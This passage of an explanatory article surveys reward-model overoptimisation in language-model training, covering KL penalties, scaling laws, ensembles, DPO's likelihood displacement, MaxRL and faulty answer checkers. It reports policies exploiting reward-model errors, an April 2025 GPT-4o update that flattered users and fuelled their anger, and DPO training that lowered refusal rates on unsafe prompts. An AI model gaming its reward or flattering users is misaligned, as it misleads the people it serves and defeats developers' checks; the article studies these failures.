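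Other experiments show that the penalty helps, but they usually compare the policies at the end of training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. This is compatible with the early-stopping explanation, because a long run without the penalty can go far past the peak, while a suitable penalty holds the policy near it. When the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar replies, the policy did better without the penalty. This suggests that a KL penalty usually helps by keeping the policy away from replies the reward model overrates, though it also keeps the policy away from some good ones. As of 2026, most developers who train on human feedback still use such a penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

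Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. If the same constants applied in every round and the distances d added up, k rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. In the worked curve at a KL of 100 (d = 10), four rounds would add 2.8 to a score of 0.39. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

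### How much optimisation a given number of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its starting point, then the achievable gain in true reward grows like

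√( min( log M, K ) )

Their theory treats fine-tuning as selection from a large pool of possible replies, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here a number, not the function in the reward model's loss). For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is suitable. The starting policy chooses among the suitable replies without information about their rewards, while the improved policy can use the results of M comparisons.

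Two separate limits apply. The first comes from K. A general inequality relating KL divergence to averages gives, for every t > 0,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the very best replies, even with perfect information.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected value of the best is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together,

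gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the annotators' choices are noisy.

With p = 1%, increasing the number of comparisons M by a factor of 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, which is less than double. Doubling M again to 600,000 adds only 0.16σ. Each doubling of the data justifies increasing the matching KL budget K by only about 0.7.

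The theory explains why gains level off but not, by itself, why they reverse. In the construction, the proxy score of each reply is its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a reply that has not been compared with any other gets the average score. Under the paper's assumptions, each policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, and a larger KL budget never does harm. A neural network, however, can give a very high score to a reply unlike any in its training data.

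In the experiments, the gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site, and paired the replies to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

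The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peaks for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy trained on error-free labels. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy it can't distinguish √(log M) from log M, because √(log M) is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted better, with R² between 0.970 and 0.989. When the researchers sampled noisy labels, which differed from the error-free ones in 33.6% of cases, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy.

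Instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled replies by the exponential of their proxy scores. This approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective and gave similar results, but a real training run may not reach that optimum. The researchers also located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have, so the law describes the best a developer could do by stopping at exactly the right moment.

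### Accurate on average and still unsafe to optimise

Testing the reward model thoroughly before using it does not always prevent these problems. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed test error there are realistic data distributions for which the guarantee fails.

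They measure the reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the data distribution, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They measure the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if fully optimising any reward model with an average error of at most ε produces a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

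The positive result holds only if every possible output has some chance of appearing in the data. The permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible replies of 20 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−94, and no developer could get the error that low.

Lukas Fluri outlines a short proof of the negative result in a summary of the paper. If a bad policy's outputs together make up less than ε of the data, a reward model could give those outputs the highest score and be exactly right everywhere else. This model is wrong on less than ε of the data, and by no more than the full range, so its average error is below ε, but the bad policy still maximises its score.

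Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but these can be written in countless styles, such as with every space replaced by a cat emoji. If that style makes up one in 10,000 of the test replies, a reward model that gives it the highest reward can still have an average error of only 0.0001. Collecting examples of that style would fix this case but not others. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no outputs in common (a hundred when ε = 0.01), no data distribution is safe, because the data can't give all of them enough weight.

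A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.05. The penalised optimum gives that reply half the probability if its score is 0.69 higher than that of every other reply, since e^(0.69/0.05) is about a million. The reply would almost never appear in comparisons sampled from the reference model, so training on those comparisons would do very little to stop the reward model from giving it such a high score.

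These are worst-case results. The theorem shows that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one, and Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. The experiments with gold models are better evidence of what typically happens. The theorem is still a good reason not to rely on average test error alone, because that average gives the least weight to replies that a policy might produce only after training.

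### Training several reward models

If one reward model overrates a strange reply, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting values for the final layer and the data in a different order. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation;
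- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose five reward models give one reply scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and all give another reply 1.2. The first reply has the higher mean, 1.6. But its lowest score is 0.9, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 0.88. Both are below 1.2, so the second reply ranks higher under both cautious methods.

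The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and, in most cases, reward models with 44 million. In some runs, Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to match typical disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious method overoptimised, even when some labels were wrong, but the mean did in that case. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models with correct labels, and by up to about 75% when some were wrong.

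Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious methods reduced it but did not stop it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably hurt performance. With a single reward model and wrong labels, stopping overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse. When PPO maximised the five models' mean score, their disagreement grew to two to three times its starting level, which suggests that the policy was moving towards replies that only some of them overrated. With uncertainty-weighted optimisation and wrong labels, disagreement rose by only about 20%.

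An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If all five overrate long replies by the same amount, the variance is zero and the lowest score is too high as well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles were considerably more robust than single reward models, particularly when the members came from different pretraining runs, but that policies still exploited the errors the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Training more models on the same comparisons is unlikely to remove a bias introduced by the annotators. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, can overoptimise too.

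### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

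OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of many reward signals, so adding a signal can change which reply scores highest even if the other signals stay the same. In a made-up case, a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval is added with a weight of 0.5, the candid reply has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.23 to 1.14.

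OpenAI believes that something like this happened. In what it called an early assessment, it said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more definitely that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so that signal's contribution remains an inference. The posts also give no measurements from different stages of training, so they don't show whether the model became more sycophantic as training went on, as in overoptimisation, or whether the new mix of rewards favoured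 flattery from the start.

OpenAI's account of its own tests is more certain, since it knows what it ran. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

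OpenAI's A/B tests normally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and the same kind of rating was now part of the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, the tests share that error with the training and may not reveal it, much as a test set labelled by the original annotators repeats their mistakes. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

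The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

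## Training objectives that lie between the two

Reinforcement learning against a reward model differs from supervised learning in both its data and its objective. Two newer methods each change only one of these. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, starts from the KL-penalised reward objective but trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning samples from the policy but maximises a log-likelihood, as supervised learning does. These methods help to show whether errors grow because the policy generates its own data or because of the objective.

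### Preference training as classification

DPO does without a separate reward model by reading a reward off the policy. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is q = π₀ exp(r/β) / Z, and solving this for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( q(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

So every policy π is optimal for some reward, namely β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting this implicit reward into the usual loss for reward models gives the DPO loss. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one,

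loss = −E[ log σ(h) ], where h = β log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π₀(l) )

This is a two-class classification loss. The developers take a pair from the dataset, compute the probability of each answer under the policy and the reference model, and adjust the policy to widen the margin h. They don't sample from the policy or score its outputs during training.

Suppose two answers both start with probability 0.10 and β is 0.1. At the start h is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Later the preferred answer has fallen to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. Then

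h = 0.1 × ( log 0.5 − log 0.01 ) = 0.1 × ( −0.69 + 4.61 ) = 0.39

and the loss has improved to about 0.517, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer would have counted the same change as a deterioration, from 2.30 to 3.00. The two answers have also lost a combined probability of 0.149, which must have gone to other answers. The DPO loss is the same whether those answers are excellent or dangerous.

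### A loss with no finite minimum

Preference datasets are often separable, meaning that some policy could rank every pair the way the annotators did. A large network can easily do this if each pair appears only once. But the loss −log σ(h) is above zero for every finite margin h and falls as h grows, so the policy can always lower the loss by widening its margins.

Most of that widening has to come from lowering the rejected answer's probability. In the example, raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.10 to almost 1 would add only 0.23 to h. A loss of 0.1 requires an h of about 2.25, so the rejected answer's probability would have to drop to about one in six billion. With a larger β, a smaller change gives the same loss, but the loss still approaches zero only as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty in the original objective was meant to prevent such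 extremes. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces −log σ(h) with (h − 1)², which is smallest at h = 1.

Disagreement between annotators also makes the best margin finite. If 90% prefer w and 10% prefer l, the loss is smallest where σ(h) = 0.9, at h ≈ 2.2. Random label errors would also keep the margin finite if many people judged each pair, but with one label per pair, a large network can fit the wrong labels too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives suspect comparisons less weight, and tests it on flipped labels in a simulation where the true parameters are known. Plain DPO's relative error was higher than this version's by 0.25 under random flips and by 0.14 under flips that depended on the answers' features. Relative error counts parameters that are too small as wrong even if they rank answers correctly, so it probably overstates the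 harm from random flips.

A finite margin still leaves the other answers unconstrained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and two comparisons, which rank the first two answers in opposite orders. The loss is at its minimum whenever training favours neither of those two. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 0.5 has the same loss as one that gives each 0.01 and the remaining 0.98 to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

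### Preferred answers that lose probability

The effect in the example with 0.05 and 0.001 also occurs in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and reproduced it in a very simple setting. They gave a language model a statement and had it say in a single token whether it agreed. After fine-tuning the model on the preferred tokens, they trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability had fallen at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

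| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless, because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

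This happens because of how the network represents tokens. It computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from the prompt, and each token has its own list of weights. The token's logit is the sum of the products of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights. Suppose each token has two weights, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.2, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). If No is preferred over Never, the direction is (−0.2, −1). A step of that size changes the logits by −0.2 for No, −1.24 for Never and +0.2 for Yes. The margin between No and Never widens as intended, but Yes gains on both. The first weight represents the negativity that No and Never share, so it almost cancels in the subtraction, and the small remainder of −0.2 raises the logit of Yes.

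For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states of the two answers. They trained models on sets of 512 comparisons with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, though they gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

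The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of replies to unsafe prompts from two chat models, marked refusals as preferred, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred replies also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

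These labels reasonably marked the better of two refusals. The damage came from a loss that uses only the difference between the two refusals.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether quality rises and then falls under DPO, as it does in training against a reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each at seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset.

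The win rate first rose with KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Repetition can't explain this decline, because no run had yet repeated any examples. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO deteriorated little or not at all.

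The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

A developer would have had little warning of the decline, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well among models of the same size. Falling probabilities for the preferred answers are not a reliable warning either, since the win rate improved at first as those probabilities fell and declined only after they had fallen further. This is compatible with the results of Razin and colleagues, because some of the displaced probability goes to answers that are just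 as good. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so the policies were not only learning to write longer summaries.

Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when training does not search for high scores by sampling the policy's own outputs. DPO keeps widening the margins between preferred and rejected answers, which also changes the probability of unjudged answers. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. Both sequences lost probability, and sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of it. Reinforcement learning would have sampled and scored such outputs once they became common, although a faulty reward model might have scored them highly.

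### Online and offline preference training

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is online, since the policy trains on its own outputs, and DPO is offline. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so it is odd that training one first should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policies if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and both optimisations are exact.

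In practice, online training usually works better than offline training. To isolate the reason, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both, with the same comparisons, starting model and settings. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and used the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries as a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the human-written ones.

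| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Then offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Then offline DPO followed by online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Swamy and colleagues think that online training outperforms DPO because recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. On their account, a good reward model can therefore be learned from fewer examples, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for such simple rewards. DPO has to find the policy directly, among many more candidates. Two of their findings support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences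 better than policies used as reward models, even when both used the same network and data.

They then tested tasks where the advantage should vanish. With summaries of only two words, judging and writing should be about equally hard, and online training after offline DPO added about one percentage point at most. Online training added nothing when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model for that score would have to encode the reference, and writing the best summary would then only require copying it.

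A rival explanation is that the fixed comparisons cover too few answers. Song, Swamy and others proved in 2024 that DPO needs broader coverage than online methods, because it can't control how far the policy drifts on answers missing from the data. This fits the runaway probabilities that Rafailov and colleagues observed. Swamy and colleagues reply that both of their routes used the same regularisation, and that in other work, adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples has not fully closed the gap.

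Their own results are also consistent with the other explanation. In one experiment, the offline comparisons also came from the fine-tuned model's own samples, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the same starting model did only about as well as offline DPO, which suggests that the source of the answers explains part of the original gap. The two-word result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since a fixed dataset covers two-word summaries much more thoroughly than long ones. The ROUGE-L result is better evidence for the explanation that judging is simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclusively rule out the other factors, and both explanations may well be right.

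### Maximising the logarithm of the success rate

Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) samples answers from the policy, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but maximises a different objective. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. MaxRL maximises the average of log p over prompts, instead of the average of p. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, this multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by 1/p. A prompt that the policy solves half the time gets a weight of 2, and one that it solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% increases the MaxRL objective as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%, whereas it increases the ordinary objective only a fiftieth as much.

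MaxRL makes a small change to REINFORCE. For each prompt, the policy samples N answers, of which K earn the reward. REINFORCE sums ∇ log π over the K successes and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. With a baseline subtracted, MaxRL gives each success an advantage of (N − K)/K and each failure −1. If there are 16 answers, a single success gets +15, while eight successes get +1 each.

The policy learns nothing from a group with no successes, so a finite number of samples also limits the weight. With the baseline, the average weight is (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)) / p.

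| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO (large group) | MaxRL, 16 samples | MaxRL, 128 samples | Exact log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 72.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With 16 samples, MaxRL's weight on the hardest prompts is not far above GRPO's. The two differ most clearly on easy prompts, where GRPO's weight rises again. *SERA* (2026) points out that this uneven cap can also change the direction of a step that combines many prompts. It assigns more samples to prompts with low success rates.

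The ImageNet experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests the objective most directly. In that experiment, REINFORCE failed and supervised training worked. MaxRL, like REINFORCE, received rewards of 1 or 0 for its own sampled guesses, but with enough samples its results closely followed those of supervised training. The difficulty of learning rare right answers therefore came from the objective in this case, and sampling was a problem only when there were too few samples.

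MaxRL also improved results on tasks with no supervised equivalent. On a million computer-generated mazes, it did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO, a form of REINFORCE with a baseline, did with 128 samples. Over 50 passes through a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving.

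Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it was more likely than both GRPO and the base model to find at least one right answer in many attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. However, *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between the two kinds of weighting in early runs, though these were not a controlled comparison.

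### Maximum-likelihood training with wrong rewards

The 1/p weight depends on how often the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the earlier question, the key wrongly lists C, which has probability 0.05. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised C's logit by only 0.048, but MaxRL, with enough samples, raises it by 0.95, as much as supervised learning does. MaxRL therefore removes the protection that expected reward gave against reinforcing a rare wrong answer.

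Random errors act differently, removing much of the extra emphasis on hard prompts. Suppose a checker randomly reverses one verdict in ten. It then accepts an answer with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the weight on ∇p becomes 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.8p). For a prompt solved 1% of the time, the weight is 7.4 instead of 100, and it never exceeds 8 for any prompt. Correct answers still gain on average.

The steps also become noisier. On that prompt, 92% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the policy produces so many wrong answers for the checker to accept by mistake. On a prompt solved 90% of the time, only about 1% are wrong. In a batch of these two prompts, expected reward gives wrong answers 12% of the positive weight, the same as their share of all accepted answers. MaxRL gives both prompts the same total positive weight before subtracting the baseline, which raises the wrong answers' share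 of that weight to 46%.

Wrongly rejected answers do less harm when the objective is log p than when it is expected reward. If a checker rejects half of the correct answers to a prompt at random, the acceptance rate falls from p to p/2. Because log(p/2) = log p − log 2, the gradient of the log objective is unchanged, whereas the gradient of expected reward is halved. This could matter in practice, since *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The benefit requires enough samples to find an accepted answer, and it disappears if rejections depend on the answer's format, because training then favours the accepted format.

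The experimental evidence is limited. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, Budianu and Bejar trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Randomly reversing 10% of the training rewards cut its single-attempt accuracy from 51.3% to 29.8%. The chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%, so the model could still find most of the solutions but produced them less consistently. When Budianu and Bejar applied the weights to recorded answers with simulated errors, wrong answers received up to 42% of the weight. They ran each training setting only once, for 50 steps, and these figures alone don't show that MaxRL tolerates errors worse than GRPO does.

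*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to continuous scores by maximising the log-probability of exceeding a randomly chosen score. At each score level, the sampled answers above it share one unit of credit equally. If four answers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the first three get 0.05 each and the last gets 0.75, which is 15 times as much credit for a score only 4.5 times as high. On a task of making programs run faster, this helped the policy learn from rare good solutions, while GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program. But the method does not correct errors in the scores, so if the 0.9 came from a reward model that overrates a strange answer, that answer would still get most of the credit.

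Budianu and Bejar had some success limiting the damage from wrong rewards. Giving less weight early in training to prompts with few accepted answers improved both single-attempt and 32-attempt accuracy. Discarding the accepted answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, on the assumption that the checker had accepted them by mistake, raised single-attempt accuracy to 47.0% but lowered 32-attempt accuracy to 70.0%, because it also removed rare correct solutions. In the recorded answers, requiring a second language model to agree before an answer counted as correct cut the weight on wrong answers by a factor of about 2.5, even though that model accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers it checked.

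## Answer checkers that err at random or use a wrong key

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an answer checker instead of a reward model. In mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code on tests. The reward is usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most open models built for step-by-step reasoning now train with it.

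Checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected replies in which 38.5% were correct, and most of those used a language, format or notation that the checker did not recognise. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the same answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Answer keys contain mistakes too. In HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

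Random errors change from one visit to a question to the next, whereas a wrong key repeats the same error.

### The difference between two acceptance rates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition for when training with a faulty checker improves a model. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

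J = t − f

A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a checker that always gives the wrong verdict has J = −1.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p. Its average reward is pt + (1 − p)f, which equals f + Jp. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the advantages:

right answers: t − (f + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong answers: f − (f + Jp) = −Jp

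The expected push on the logit of the right answer is its probability p times its advantage, or Jp(1 − p). With a perfect checker it would be p(1 − p), so random errors multiply it by J. If J is positive, p rises toward 1. If J is 0, the average push is zero and the policy drifts only by chance. If J is negative, p falls toward 0. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed but not the direction.

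For example, take a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.5, and a policy that is right 20% of the time. The checker accepts 40% of all answers, made up of 16% that are right and 24% that are wrong. Although most accepted answers are wrong, a right answer has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 and a wrong one 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The push on the right answer is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, half of what a perfect checker would give. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the push is about 0.16 with this checker and 0.40 with a perfect one, so learning is about two and a half times slower at this level of accuracy.

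Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. With a KL penalty, the errors also affect where it ends up, because the optimal policy then depends on how much higher right answers score than wrong ones, which is J on average. If β = 0.1 and the reference model is right 20% of the time, the optimal policy is right 99.98% of the time with a perfect checker, 97% with J = 0.5 and 65% with J = 0.2.

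### A test on code generation

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They ran each program on its tests and changed some verdicts at random. Training used GRPO with eight replies per problem, no KL penalty, and two passes through 10,239 problems. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

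| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, with almost no gain at J = 0. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that replies may have grown too long as the model got worse. The training software cuts off such replies and gives them a reward of 0, which would push J down further.

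The two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain why. If every problem started at the average success rate of 12.8%, the standard deviation of the rewards would be 0.19 with the checker that rejects right programs and 0.44 with the one that accepts wrong programs. Dividing by these values would make the first checker's push 2.3 times as large. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the second checker. Two passes are too few to show whether every run with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, and the researchers leave that question open.

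### Training with reversed rewards

Large amounts of random error can do little damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and sampled four replies to each. On a random share of the problems they reversed all four rewards, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. The model started at 5% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the problems reversed. With 50% reversed, where J is 0, training collapsed.

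Reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions leaves J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the formula predicts slower learning in the right direction. Lv and colleagues think the model also still learns because replies with wrong final answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does limited harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", in its reply, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the replies grew too long for the model to finish in the space available.

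That result makes the robustness less impressive. Training with correct rewards reached a peak only 5.6 points higher than training with rewards for stock phrases, so most of the rise from 5% did not depend on knowing which answers were right. The 3.8 points lost to reversed rewards are substantial compared with those 5.6 points.

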